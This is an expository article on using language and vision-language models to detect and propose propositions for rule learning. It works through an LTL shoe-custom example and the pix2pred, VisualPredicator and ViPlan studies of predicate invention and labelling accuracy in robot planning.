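# Language and vision-language models as proposition detectors and vocabulary proposers for rule learning

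## Propositions, detectors and rule learners

Rule learning is a branch of machine learning that finds explicit statements, mostly if-then rules, that fit a set of examples. It produces a line or two of logic, whereas a neural network trained on the same examples would produce many numerical weights. Engineers have used it to find what distinguishes a program's correct runs from its faulty ones. Artificial intelligence researchers have used it to infer a robot's goal, or a group's customs, from recorded behaviour.

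Any such rule consists of propositions joined by logical words. A proposition is a statement that is true or false of one observation, as "there are shoes by the door" is true or false of a photograph of a hallway. A camera produces only pixels, so something has to determine from them which propositions are true before the search for a rule can start. Until recently, hand-written code or human labellers did most of this work. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models and vision-language models (VLMs) for this. VLMs take images and text and answer in text or with similarity scores. Researchers have also begun to ask these models which propositions are worth using.

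A system that learns rules from raw data therefore has three parts. The vocabulary is the set of propositions a rule may use. The detector determines whether each proposition holds in a given observation. The rule learner, using only the detector's outputs, searches for a rule over the vocabulary that fits the examples.

### A rule about shoes

Suppose a household robot watches a hallway through a camera and has to learn the house custom that people take off their shoes when they come in if there are shoes by the door. Its vocabulary has three propositions: `enters` (somebody is coming in), `shoes_at_door` (there are shoes by the door) and `shoes_off` (the person who came in has no shoes on). One visit might look like this.

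| Moment | What the camera shows | Propositions the detector marks true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty hallway, three pairs of shoes on the mat | `shoes_at_door` |
| 1 | A woman in boots steps through the door | `enters`, `shoes_at_door` |
| 2 | She bends down and pulls at the laces | `shoes_at_door` |
| 3 | She stands in the hallway in her socks | `shoes_at_door`, `shoes_off` |

The right-hand column, read downwards, is the trace of the visit, a sequence of sets that each hold the propositions true at one moment. Formally, the detector is a function from observations to subsets of the vocabulary, and a vocabulary of three propositions has eight subsets. The rule learner receives only the trace, so it cannot use other details in the pictures, such as the laces or signs of the weather on her coat.

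The custom itself, written as a formula, is

`G((enters AND shoes_at_door) implies F shoes_off)`

G and F come from linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for sequences that engineers mostly use to specify how software and hardware should behave. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) explains G as "in all present and future time steps" and F as "in some present or future time step". The formula therefore means that at every moment, if somebody is coming in and there are shoes by the door, then that person's shoes are off now or later. In the visit above, nobody is coming in at moments 0, 2 and 3, so the implication holds by default. At moment 1 both halves of the condition hold, and `shoes_off` is true at moment 3, so the implication holds there too and the formula is true of the trace.

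LTL has two further basic operators. X means "at the next moment". The formula `p U q`, "p until q", holds if q is true now or at some later moment and p is true at every moment before that. With U one can write a stricter house rule, `G(enters implies (in_hallway U shoes_off))`, under which the guest may not leave the hallway with shoes on. (It would need a fourth proposition in the vocabulary.)

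Logicians first defined LTL over infinite sequences. Recordings end, so "eventually" has to mean "before the recording stops", and *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) adapts the definition this way. A guest who unlaces her boots ten seconds after the camera switches off has therefore broken a rule that requires her to unlace them eventually.

### What the rule learner does

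Neider and Roy's survey gives the standard form of the task. The learner receives positive examples (traces of acceptable behaviour) and negative ones (traces of unacceptable behaviour), and must return the smallest formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. Size is the number of distinct subformulas. Without the size requirement, a learner could list the places where each positive trace differs from each negative one, which would fit the examples perfectly but be no use for judging new traces.

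A few invented visits show how the examples shape the rule. The woman with the boots is a positive example. A plumber who comes in past the row of shoes on the mat and keeps his work shoes on is a negative one, and a neighbour who keeps her shoes on when the mat is bare is another positive one. A search for the smallest formula that fits all three can stop at `shoes_at_door implies F shoes_off`. This is not the custom, because it leaves out entering and, having no G, checks for shoes by the door only at the first moment. A quiet evening with shoes on the mat and no visitors, added as a positive example, rules it out. That evening's trace differs from the plumber's only in `enters`, so every formula that fits must then mention `enters`. A negative example in which two guests arrive and only the first takes off his shoes would rule out formulas that stop checking after the first arrival.

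When one of the two guests is in socks and the other in boots, it is unclear whether `shoes_off` is true. The usual remedy is a predicate, which is a proposition with slots for objects, such as `ShoesOff(x)`, or `OnTop(x, y)` for one thing lying on another. Filling the slots gives a proposition, such as `ShoesOff(plumber)`. In robot planning, *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a predicate as a name, a list of typed slots, and a classifier that returns true or false for a state and the objects in the slots, so the detector is part of the predicate.

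People rarely demonstrate rule violations to a household robot, so its learner may see only positive traces. The smallest formula true of every positive trace is `true`, which rules out nothing. Neider and Roy describe avoiding this by fixing a maximum size and asking for a formula that fits the examples and is as strong as possible, meaning that no other fitting formula within that size implies it.

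*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) turns the search for a formula into a series of satisfiability problems for a logic solver, while Kasenberg and Scheutz use genetic programming, balancing a formula's fit against its length. Other learners accept a formula that misclassifies a few examples, which matters when the labels contain mistakes. All of these methods learn from traces rather than photographs.

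### Vocabularies and detectors built by hand

In most of this work, someone wrote the vocabulary and the detector for one domain before learning began. For example, one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's test cases is a simulated vacuum cleaner in a dirty room. Two of its propositions are `roomClean`, true exactly when the variable for the amount of dirt is zero, and `batteryDead`, true exactly when the battery variable is zero. This detector is very transparent, and it works because it has direct access to the simulator's variables.

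Writing detectors by hand quickly becomes laborious outside such toy worlds. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that must reach a certain spot, find the object with a certain ID and check that it weighs less than a limit. According to the paper, the usual approach needs one hand-made function to test whether the robot's distance from the object is below a threshold, and another to check the ID and look up the weight in an inventory database. A different task in the same warehouse will probably need new functions. The paper instead puts the arithmetic into the formula and lets a general-purpose solver evaluate it. This keeps every condition explicit, provided the state is given as numbers and identifiers, but a picture of a hallway has no variable for shoes.

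In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, the detector is called a labelling function. It often serves a reward machine, an automaton that tracks the agent's progress through a task and gives reward along the way. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), the labelling function first converts each state into a truth assignment, and the automaton then runs over the resulting sequence. The background definitions in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) include a "(perfect) labelling function", one that makes no errors. Parac and Ardon (2026) object in *RM-VLM* that people must engineer a new labelling function for each environment, and that it often depends on the environment's internal state, which an agent working from images may not have.

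A hand-built vocabulary also limits what can be learned. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) models agents that infer the norms of a small simulated society by watching the others. The obligations have nearly the same form as the shoe rule, with a condition that triggers the duty, a condition that discharges it, and a deadline. For example, agents in the cleaner role who find the river more than 30% polluted must have cleaned it within 20 steps. The learner infers which of 68 possible norms are in force. The designers generated these norms beforehand by combining predicates and numerical thresholds, so the learner cannot form a hypothesis about a custom for which they wrote no predicate, however long it watches.

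The hallway robot could fail because its detector is wrong or because its vocabulary lacks a proposition it needs. If its designer coded `shoes_at_door` as "shoe-shaped objects within a metre of the door", the detector will miss shoes kept on a rack in the stairwell, even though the proposition is the right one. In a house where the real signal is the slippers that the hosts put out for guests, the detector may work perfectly, but the vocabulary has no proposition about slippers.

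### The same design in image classification

Image classification researchers arrived at this arrangement independently. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) grades the severity of knee arthritis from x-rays in two steps. A function g maps the x-ray to concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and a function f maps those concepts to a grade. The prediction is f(g(x)), so it depends on the x-ray only through the concepts. In the terms used above, the list of concepts is the vocabulary and g is the detector. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calls the two steps "concept detectors" and a "front-end model".

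The last part is usually a linear layer, which is looser than a logical formula. It computes a weighted sum, and the weights show how much each concept counted, although Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for the x-rays. The design is attractive because a person can correct the concepts before the last part uses them. If the model reports a bone spur and the radiologist sees an artefact of the image, she can change that one value and the model recomputes the grade. The hallway robot can be corrected in the same way. If someone removes `shoes_at_door` from moment 1, the rule no longer requires anything of the guest.

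Koh and colleagues needed training images that people had annotated with concepts. Such annotations are expensive, and most applications have none, which is much of the reason researchers began using VLMs.

### Two jobs for a foundation model

Language models and vision-language models (VLMs) are foundation models, meaning large models trained on very broad data and reused for tasks they weren't specifically trained for. In a rule-learning system, they can detect propositions and propose vocabulary.

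As a detector, a VLM decides whether a proposition holds in an image. A user can ask it directly ("are there shoes by the door?") or, if the model scores how well a text matches an image, use the score for "shoes by the door" as the answer. No one has to write code to detect shoes, and the model may also count a rack in the stairwell. As a proposer, the model suggests propositions for the vocabulary. Given a few recorded visits, it might suggest `slippers_put_out`, `floor_is_carpeted` or `guest_is_carrying_something`, and the rule learner then finds which of these help separate good visits from bad ones.

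A system can use a model to detect propositions, to propose them, or both. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, keep a vocabulary written by experts and use VLMs only to label data with it. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, use a language model only as a proposer. Their setting is inductive logic programming, a branch of rule learning for data already in the form of logical facts. The language model invents new predicates and defines each one in the programming language Prolog, which then deduces where the predicate holds, without a neural network. Athalye and colleagues use a VLM for both jobs and a separate search to choose among the proposed predicates. Parac and Ardon split the jobs between a language model, which writes the propositions from a description of the task, and a VLM, which finds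 them in images. Their language model also writes the automaton, and no rule learner is involved.

Proposing a useless proposition, such as `guest_is_carrying_something`, does limited harm because a rule learner with enough examples will drop it, though with few examples it may fit by accident. A detector's wrong label, however, goes into the trace, and the learner has no picture to check it against.

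### Who decides what counts as shoes at the door

The usual argument for learning rules is that people can inspect them. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* justifies its choice of LTL partly on the grounds that logical formulas are relatively easy for humans to understand. Full inspectability means that a person can read, check and correct whatever produces a decision, and the shoe rule does well on all three. Anyone who has had G and F explained can read it. A member of the household can object that it should make an exception for plumbers, and somebody can add one.

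When a VLM is the detector, a neural network determines what counts as "shoes at the door", and the formula contains only the name. The proposition's extension is the set of observations in which the detector marks it as true, whatever its name suggests. This set may differ from the one the household has in mind. It may include boots in a framed photograph or leave out sandals. It may even depend on whether there is a doormat, if shoes and doormats mostly appeared together in the training images. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) argues that in concept bottleneck models, a concept labelled "has stripes" may in fact depend on textures or the background, and that the user cannot tell because the concept predictor is a black box. Olivieri and colleagues similarly argue that treating labelling functions in general as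 black boxes "undermines the interpretability of the logical formulas".

Detectors can move the opacity from the decision into the labels, but the hallway robot's decisions still seem easier to check than those of a network that goes straight from video to "this guest was rude". The robot produces small claims, such as "there are shoes by the door", that anybody can check against the photograph in a second, without training. But people check only some pictures, and the detector also labels pictures that nobody will look at. The worth of the readable formula therefore depends on how well the detector's behaviour on the checked scenes predicts its behaviour on the rest, an empirical question that tests of concept labels try to settle.

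If the detector does respond to the doormat rather than to shoes, the robot will eventually tell a visitor to take off her shoes in a house where everyone keeps theirs on. The log will show that `enters` and `shoes_at_door` were both true when she came in and that the rule was applied correctly, so nobody will find the mistake by reading the formula.

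## Inventing predicates for robot planning: pix2pred and VisualPredicator

The hallway robot could apply its rule to wrong labels for years, because a custom about shoes predicts nothing that could turn out false. A robot that plans, by contrast, uses its rules to predict what its own actions will do, and if it predicts a clear table where there is still a cup, its plan fails. Two systems therefore choose their vocabulary by how well it supports planning. In each, a VLM proposes far more predicates than the task needs, and a search keeps a small set that works well with a planner, a pattern known as propose-then-select. pix2pred (Athalye and colleagues) learns from recorded demonstrations, while *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lets a simulated robot learn from its own attempts.

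### Rules for wiping a table

Athalye and colleagues assume that the robot already has skills, such as picking up an object or wiping a surface, but doesn't know when each skill works or what it changes. pix2pred learns this as a set of operators. An operator lists the propositions that must hold before the skill is used (its preconditions), those that the skill makes true and those that it makes false. The five operators below are the paper's example from a task called Cleanup, in which Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, has to clear and wipe tables. The table leaves out the slot for the robot that several of these predicates have.

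| Skill | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up from a table | `HandEmpty`, `IsOn(object, table)` | `Holding(object)`, `NoObjectsOnTop(table)` | `HandEmpty`, `IsOn(object, table)` |
| Pick up from the floor | `HandEmpty`, `IsOnFloor(object)` | `Holding(object)` | `HandEmpty` |
| Dump a bin onto the floor | `HandEmpty`, `InsideContainer(object, bin)` | `IsOnFloor(object)` | `InsideContainer(object, bin)` |
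| Wipe | `Holding(object)`, `IsEraser(object)`, `NoObjectsOnTop(table)` | `WipedOfMarkerScribbles(table)` | nothing |
| Put in a bin | `Holding(object)` | `HandEmpty`, `InsideContainer(object, bin)` | `Holding(object)` |

For the planner, a state is the set `s` of propositions that are true. An operator with preconditions `P`, add effects `A` and delete effects `D` applies if `P` is a subset of `s`. The planner predicts the next state, `(s \ D) ∪ A`, by removing the propositions that become false and adding those that become true. A standard search program can then chain operators until it reaches the goal.

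In one test, the eraser starts at the bottom of a narrow bin, and the goal is a wiped table with the eraser back in the bin. With these operators, the planner can dump the bin, pick the eraser up from the floor, wipe the table, and put the eraser away, a sequence that appeared in no demonstration. The researchers supplied `Holding`, `HandEmpty`, `InsideContainer` and `WipedOfMarkerScribbles`, the last two because they needed them to state the goals, and the VLM proposed the other predicates.

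### From pictures to candidates

The training data for Cleanup are six demonstrations, photographed from the viewpoint of a person doing the task. In four, the person clears an object off a table, picks up an eraser and wipes. In the other two, they dump an object out of a narrow bin and put it into another. Each demonstration is a sequence of pictures with a named skill between one picture and the next.

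pix2pred gives the VLM one demonstration at a time, with the pictures in order, the skills and the names of the objects, and asks for ground atoms, which is the planning literature's term for propositions made by filling a predicate's slots. The prompt also asks for synonyms and antonyms of everything proposed. Athalye and colleagues want this excess because the later search cannot supply a missing predicate.

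A program then deletes atoms that mention an object missing from the demonstration, such as `Inside(apple, room1)` when no object is named `room1`. It turns the remaining atoms into predicates by replacing each object with a slot of the right type (called lifting), so that `OnTop(apple, short_round_coffee_table)` becomes `OnTop(movable, table)`, and then removes duplicates. In most domains, more than 100 distinct predicates remain. In the two real-robot tasks, the VLM sometimes proposed over 1,000 atoms and had to be limited to 25 per demonstration.

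The same VLM then labels every state. For each picture, one prompt lists all the atoms, and the VLM labels each atom true, false or unknown. Athalye and colleagues think a separate query for each atom would probably be more accurate, though much slower. From the second picture onwards, the prompt also contains the previous picture, its labels and the skill that came between. The VLM then describes the changes it expects and the changes visible in the pictures before it gives labels. During training, the VLM also checks its answers in response to another prompt.

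The system counts a VLM answer of "unknown" as false, which has odd results. In a sample exchange from a simulated burger kitchen, the robot picks up a bun, and the VLM correctly changes `empty(robot)` from true to false. For `available(robot)`, `busy(robot)` and `free(robot)`, it answers "unknown" both before and after, so the robot is recorded as neither busy nor free.

### Selection by a planning objective

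At this point pix2pred has a hundred-odd predicates of very uneven quality and a truth value for each in every state. Where numerical measurements of the objects exist, as in the simulators, it adds predicates that compare a measurement with a threshold. The search that follows is hill-climbing, and it works like this:

1. Start with no selected predicates.
2. For each predicate left in the pool, add it provisionally to the selected ones, learn operators from the demonstrations with that vocabulary, and compute a score `J` for the result. Lower is better.
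3. Keep the predicate that gave the lowest `J` and take it out of the pool.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the best addition lowers `J` by no more than a fixed threshold.
5. Return the selected predicates, together with those needed to state the goals, and the operators learned from them.

The score comes from Silver and colleagues (2023), who developed it for clean, hand-made features. *ExoPredicator* (2025), a later system that uses the same kind of score, describes it as favoring vocabularies with which the planner finds plans similar to the successful demonstrations after little searching. No one specifies in advance how many predicates to keep or what they should describe.

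Step 2 must learn operators from labels that contain mistakes. pix2pred first groups the recorded transitions (a state, a skill and the state after it) by skill and by which labels changed and how. Those changes become the operator's effects. The preconditions would ordinarily be the propositions labeled true at the start of every transition in the group, but then a single wrong label could remove a real precondition. In the simulated domains, pix2pred therefore keeps a proposition as a precondition if it holds at the start of at least 80% of the group's transitions. It also discards any operator that accounts for less than 5% of its skill's transitions, since a wrong label often puts a transition in a small group of its own. For the robot tasks, these thresholds are 100% and 40%, respectively.

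The search is slow because scoring one candidate vocabulary can take many seconds, and with 100 predicates in the pool, the first round alone requires scoring 100 candidates. Athalye and colleagues also found the search sensitive to its thresholds, which they tuned on a small validation set where they could.

### What selection does to a bad proposal

If the VLM labels `raw(patty)` correctly in only some of the demonstrations, cooking appears to make `raw` false on some occasions and leave it unchanged on others. The learner then splits one skill into two operators, each with fewer examples. The planner has more to search through, and its plans match the demonstrations less closely. The VLM labelled `cooked(patty)` accurately, so using that predicate gives one operator and a better score. The search picked `cooked` from a pool that also contained `clear`, `cool`, `grilling`, `raw` and `uncook`.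 A predicate that the VLM always labels "unknown", as would happen to `available(robot)` if the pattern in the bun example continued, never changes and so cannot help any plan.

The prompt asks for synonyms because a VLM may label a predicate more accurately with one wording than another, and the search identifies the better wording without anyone checking labels by hand.

Two ablations (versions of the system with one part removed) show how much this step matters. In one, the VLM chose the vocabulary itself. It picked `Cooked` and `Chopped`, which were useful, but also `Raw`, `Available` and `Whole`, which were redundant and inconsistently labelled. This version did worse than the full system on all four task distributions in the comparison. The other version kept the whole pool of predicates and failed entirely. The VLM therefore seems good at proposing predicates but poor at selecting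 them, at least when it can't try them out.

Selection favors predicates that change at the right moments and doesn't test whether they mean what their names suggest. In the burger kitchen, the robot can only pick something up with an empty hand, and the sample results for three versions of the task contain three different predicates for this. One is `empty_hands(robot)`. Another checks whether the robot's `fingers` value is at most 0.5. The third is `clear(robot)`, which becomes false when the robot picks something up and true again when it puts it down. The researchers had already supplied a predicate `Clear`, which means that nothing is on top of an object. Both appear in the same preconditions, where a reader would probably mistake one for a duplicate of the other.

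Predicates invented without a VLM can be just as puzzling. In a simulated kitchen where the robot has to boil a kettle, the search kept a single new predicate, which is true when a surface's `z` value is above 1.59. In the learned operators, turning on a knob makes this predicate true of the burner, presumably because the simulator records a lit burner this way. The definition is exact but doesn't show what the predicate is for. The meaning of `cooked(patty)` is clear from its name, even though it has no definition.

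### Mistakes that show in the operators

In the shoe example, a reader could not tell from the rule that a detector was wrong. But readers can spot some of pix2pred's mistakes in the table of Cleanup operators, because operators describe change and people know a lot about how things change.

Picking an object up from the floor should make `IsOnFloor(object)` false, but the learned operator listed in the pix2pred paper has `HandEmpty` as its only delete effect. pix2pred computes effects by comparing the labels before and after an action, so the VLM presumably labeled the object as still on the floor after the demonstrator had picked it up. The mistake is mostly harmless here, and anyone can find it without knowing anything about the VLM and correct it by adding the missing delete effect.

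In the learned model, picking an object up from a table makes `NoObjectsOnTop(table)` true, however many objects were on it. The labels used to learn this are probably correct, because the demonstrations had only one object on the table. But if there were two cups, the planner would treat the table as ready to wipe after Spot removed the first. Spot could recover by relabelling the scene and replanning after each step, as Athalye and colleagues do in some of their robot runs.

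In the other robot task, Spot operates a juicer. The operator for placing a cup under the waste valve requires `IsPlastic(cup)`, which a person would easily recognize as irrelevant. Presumably the cups in the demonstrations were plastic. With the threshold at 100%, any selected predicate that was true every time becomes a precondition, whether or not it is relevant. Every demonstration is a success, so there are no failures to show which preconditions matter.

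### How well the plans worked

Athalye and colleagues tested pix2pred in three simulated domains, with 3 to 12 demonstrations per task, and on a Spot robot. The main baseline was ViLa, which has a VLM write the plan directly from the image, without predicates. One version of ViLa also received the same demonstrations in its prompt. In simulation, the two methods performed about equally on the kettle task, which takes two actions, but pix2pred did much better on burger tasks that take 15 or more. In about half of the burger tests, the robot started with an object in its hand, which never happened in training. ViLa tried to pick up new objects without putting down the one it held, while pix2pred had invented a predicate for an empty hand that let its planner handle these cases.

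On Spot, each task had five kinds of test, such as new objects, a different room or a new goal, with three starting scenes for each kind. pix2pred succeeded in all 15 Cleanup trials and ViLa with demonstrations in 11. On the juicer task, they succeeded in 10 and 5. A trial counted as a success if the system generated a correct plan, so these figures don't measure whether the robot carried it out. Fifteen trials per task is also a small sample. Both systems succeeded in all three trials of the test with the eraser in the bin. Most of ViLa's Cleanup failures came from another new goal, which required putting both an object from the floor and the eraser into the bin.

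Pix2pred failed five times on the robot, always with the juicer. Based on a manual review, the paper attributes all five failures to the VLM mislabelling a predicate at test time, while the learned model was correct. It gives the same cause for most of the failures in simulation.

This is roughly what one would expect from the design. Selection removes predicates that the VLM labels poorly in the demonstrations, but no step filters its labels in a new scene. Double-checking also happens only in training. A plan made from the starting scene uses labels from a single moment, so the prompt can't include an earlier picture or a previous action.

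The VLM also had trouble with the juicer during training. It could not reliably tell whether a cup was under a particular valve, whether the predicate was `UnderWasteValve`, `ReadyToReceiveWaste` or `WithinWasteRegion`. The researchers marked and labelled the two regions on the table, which they say was necessary to learn a reasonable model. A person also has to write a short, unambiguous description of every relevant object for each new scene. The VLMs were GPT-4o in simulation and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the robot. Both have long since been superseded, so a current model might well make fewer of these mistakes.

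### Predicates written as small programs

In pix2pred a visual predicate is only a name that goes into a prompt. Liang and colleagues, who presented VisualPredicator at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, make each predicate a short Python program that may put a question to a VLM. The VLM writes these programs too. The paper calls them neuro-symbolic predicates. Simplified, the one for holding a block looks like this:

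```
Holding(robot, block):
    if the robot's fingers are open: return false
    crop the picture to the robot and the block
    return the VLM's answer to "block 2 is held by the robot"
```

The number 2 appears because the system overlays a number on every object in the picture. As in pix2pred, the VLM also gets the previous picture, action and label, which helps when, for example, the robot's arm hides a jug's handle.

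A person can read everything in this program except how the VLM arrives at its answer. The readable part also limits the effect of the VLM's mistakes. `Holding` is false whenever the fingers are open, so a mistake by the VLM can affect the result only when the fingers are closed. Similarly, the program for `JugInMachine` returns false if the robot is holding the jug and queries the VLM only if it is not.

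Some programs don't use a VLM. For example, `JugTilted` is true when the jug's rotation differs from zero by more than 0.1. The assumption that zero means upright is written in a code comment, so a programmer can check it against the simulator.

Derived predicates are programs that use only the truth values of other predicates. The recursive predicate `OnPlate(block, plate)` is true if the block lies directly on the plate or directly on another block that is on the plate. Another derived predicate checks whether two plates carry the same number of blocks. A reader can inspect all the logic of these programs, but their results still depend on the labels of the predicates they use. If the VLM misses the contact between the lowest block and the plate, `OnPlate` is false for every block in that tower and the count for the plate is wrong.

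Only a system whose data are already logical facts, like that of Yu and colleagues, avoids this dependence.

### Learning from failed attempts

VisualPredicator uses no demonstrations. It starts with the predicates needed to state the goals and with almost empty operators, and uses these to plan for a set of training tasks. Most of the early plans fail. In one run of a coffee-making task, the first round produced 800 failed plans and solved no tasks. The system records which skills worked, which did not, and the state in each case.

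When a round brings no improvement, the VLM proposes more predicates, which join those from earlier rounds. Liang and colleagues prompt it in several ways:

- It gets pictures of states in which a skill worked and states in which it failed, and has to write a program that separates them. VLMs often found these differences hard to identify, especially in pictures unlike their training data.
- It gets pictures from before or after a successful skill and has to describe what changed. This is easier, but it misses properties that matter and never change, such as what an object is made of.
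- It gets only the existing predicates and has to build new ones from them by logic. `OnPlate` is the kind of predicate that comes from this prompt.

A search then selects a vocabulary, as in pix2pred. The planning score requires successful plans for comparison, and at first there may be none, so the system uses a score based on accuracy until there are enough. Let `N` be the number of recorded attempts, `S` the number of successful ones that some learned operator would have allowed, and `F` the number of failed ones that no operator would have allowed. The score is `(S + F) / N`, with a small penalty for each predicate in the vocabulary. The search adds one predicate at a time and usually takes a few minutes on one processor. The loop ends when a round produces no failed plans, or after a maximum number of rounds. In the coffee run, the loop took eight rounds, and the final vocabulary kept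 9 of the 46 candidate predicates.

Failures also help a learner choose preconditions. If a robot has only ever filled one cup, the jug has always been in the machine just before pouring, so a learner that keeps every condition that always held will make this a precondition. When asked to fill three cups, the robot then plans to put the jug back into the machine before each one. This almost doubles the length of the plan, and the search for a plan eventually fails. VisualPredicator looks for the shortest precondition that separates successful attempts from failed ones, and ends up requiring only that the jug has coffee in it. The same method would probably have removed `IsPlastic` from the juicer operator.

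### Results in five simulated domains

Liang and colleagues tested the system in five domains. In Cover the robot puts blocks onto marked areas, in Blocks it builds towers, and in Coffee it makes coffee and fills cups. Cover Heavy includes blocks that are too heavy to lift, so some tasks have no solution, and the right answer is that no plan exists. In Balance the robot has to discover that a machine starts only if two plates carry equal numbers of blocks. Each of five runs had 50 test tasks, with more objects and harder goals than the training tasks. The figures are the percentage of test tasks solved, from the paper's planning statistics.

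| Domain | VisualPredicator | Predicates and operators designed by hand | No VLM queries or derived predicates | No new predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Blocks | 96 | 94 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Cover Heavy | 97 | 100 | 46 | 36.7 |
| Coffee | 65.3 | 99.3 | 68 | 0 |
| Balance | 100 | 100 | 20 | 25.3 |

In four of the domains, the invented predicates did about as well as those designed by hand, which is impressive for a system that started with so little. The paper describes VisualPredicator's solve rates as near-perfect in every domain, but in Coffee it solved about two thirds of the tasks, slightly fewer than the version restricted to measurements of the objects. The paper attributes that version's weakness to its inability to tell from positions whether the jug is in the machine, which is hard to reconcile with its slightly higher solve rate there.

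It's also unclear how much of the success is due to the VLM as detector. The version in the fourth column lacks both VLM queries and derived predicates, so the comparison can't separate their effects. In Balance, the robot started with hand-made predicates for which block lies on what and mainly had to invent a way of counting, which is the readable kind of predicate. The method of learning preconditions also mattered. Switching only that method to the older one lowered the score from 96% to 12% in Blocks and from 97% to 46% in Cover Heavy.

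### Offline and online invention

SkillWrapper (2025), by Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, also uses a VLM to invent predicates and learns online. According to Athalye and colleagues, the robot explores by carrying out skills, learns from the contrast between successes and failures, and ends up with a model that is provably sound and complete (roughly, its plans work, and it finds a plan where one exists). Presumably the proof assumes something about the labels, since even perfect operators can produce a bad plan from a mislabelled starting state.

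Athalye and colleagues argue that pix2pred has an advantage because it needs no such exploration and can learn from pictures of a person at work. Eight hundred failed plans are easy to run in a simulator, but with a real robot and real coffee they would be expensive, and somebody would have to reset the scene after each one. But a robot that only watches successes can't learn that `IsPlastic` is irrelevant unless someone demonstrates the task with a glass cup. Athalye and colleagues consider the approaches complementary and suggest learning a first model from demonstrations, then refining it online.

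### When no wording helps

Selection can only choose among predicates that the VLM can label. Liang and colleagues report that their system sometimes recovers from a badly labelled predicate, because the search rejects it and a later round proposes a similar one in slightly different words, but in other cases it never recovers. For Cover Heavy, they first made the light and heavy blocks out of different materials, such as wood and metal. The VLM proposed exactly the right predicates, `IsWood` and `IsMetal`, but could not label them consistently enough for the system to build a useful model. White and black blocks also failed, but green and red ones worked.

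The essential predicate for Coffee was `JugFilled`. The VLM could not label it accurately either, so the researchers supplied it ready-made. The 65.3% in the table is the score with this help.

Liang and colleagues expect better labels in the real world, because photographs resemble what VLMs were trained on more than a simulator's crude graphics do. The juicer task in pix2pred is some evidence against relying on this, since its images were photographs and the researchers still had to mark the table. Liang and colleagues also suggest attaching a probability to each label, so that the system could record 0.9 for a jug that is probably full. Neither paper reports how often the labels were wrong, which is what the ViPlan benchmark measures. *ExoPredicator* uses the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose predicates, and simplifies the perception problem to concentrate on learning the model.

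## How often VLMs get planning predicates right: ViPlan

Wrong labels explain most of pix2pred's failures, but a failed plan doesn't show how many labels were wrong or which predicates they belonged to. Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *ViPlan*, that measures this. They wrote the vocabulary and operators by hand, so the VLM's only symbolic job is to label. They also checked that a planner can solve every household task when given the simulator's true state, so if it fails with a VLM's labels, the labels are the likely cause.

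ViPlan first appeared in 2025, but the scores below come from a later revision. The newest model it tests is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

### Two ways to use the same model

The benchmark compares two methods. In the one called Ground, the VLM serves only as a detector:

1. For the first picture, the VLM answers a yes-no question about every proposition that the vocabulary allows. A template turns `holding(bowl)` into "Is the agent holding a bowl?"
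2. A standard planning program takes the answers as the current state and looks for actions that lead to the goal.
3. Before each action, the VLM answers questions about its preconditions, and afterwards about its effects.
4. If an answer differs from what the operator predicts, the system returns to step 1 and makes a new plan.

In the Plan method, the VLM gets the picture, the goal in words, the available actions and a record of earlier attempts, and writes a whole plan. The system carries out the first action, then gives the VLM a new picture and asks for a new plan. This follows ViLa, the baseline in the pix2pred experiments.

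ViPlan tests each method on 75 tasks in each of two simulated domains, with 25 tasks at each of three levels of difficulty. In Blocksworld, three to six colored blocks stand in labelled columns, and the only action moves the top block of one column to another. In the household domain, a robot does chores such as sorting books or putting away toys. It sees only part of its surroundings, so the simulator supplies the true labels for things out of view. The Plan method receives the same information in words.

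Merler and colleagues tried 21 open models, kept the best five for the full benchmark, and added three OpenAI models for comparison. The table gives the percentage of the 75 tasks that each model solved, averaged from the paper's scores for the three levels. The seven models in the table all date from 2025, and the number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Blocksworld, Ground | Blocksworld, Plan | Household, Ground | Household, Plan |
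|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 83 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| InternVL3 78B | 76 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 36 | 1 | 4 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 33 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 7 | 9 | 5 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75 | 11 | 5 | 59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 13 | 5 | 55 |

Ground does far better than Plan in Blocksworld for every model except Gemma, and Plan does far better in the household for every model. ViPlan also tested variants of both methods, such as asking the VLM to reason step by step before it answers. Averaged over the five open models and all variants, Ground solved 46% of the Blocksworld tasks and Plan solved 9%, while in the household Ground solved 5% and Plan solved 34%. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

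Step-by-step reasoning did not help consistently, but it raised GPT-4.1's score for Plan in Blocksworld from 11% to 48%. Direct planning may therefore do poorly there partly because the model has to answer without reasoning first.

### Why the winner changes

Success in Blocksworld depends on tracking positions exactly. The picture clearly shows whether the green block is under the red one, which can't be worked out from general knowledge about blocks. When a model plans directly, it has to track every block's position while it writes the plan, and Merler and colleagues found models repeatedly trying to move a block that had another on top of it. In Ground, the planning program tracks the positions without mistakes.

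General knowledge helps a lot with household tasks. Given the instruction "put the books on the shelf", a model can guess that the robot should go to a book, pick it up, go to the shelf and put it down. Ground can't use such guesses, because it needs correct answers to questions such as whether the book is within reach, and it can't produce a plan if the answers contradict one another.

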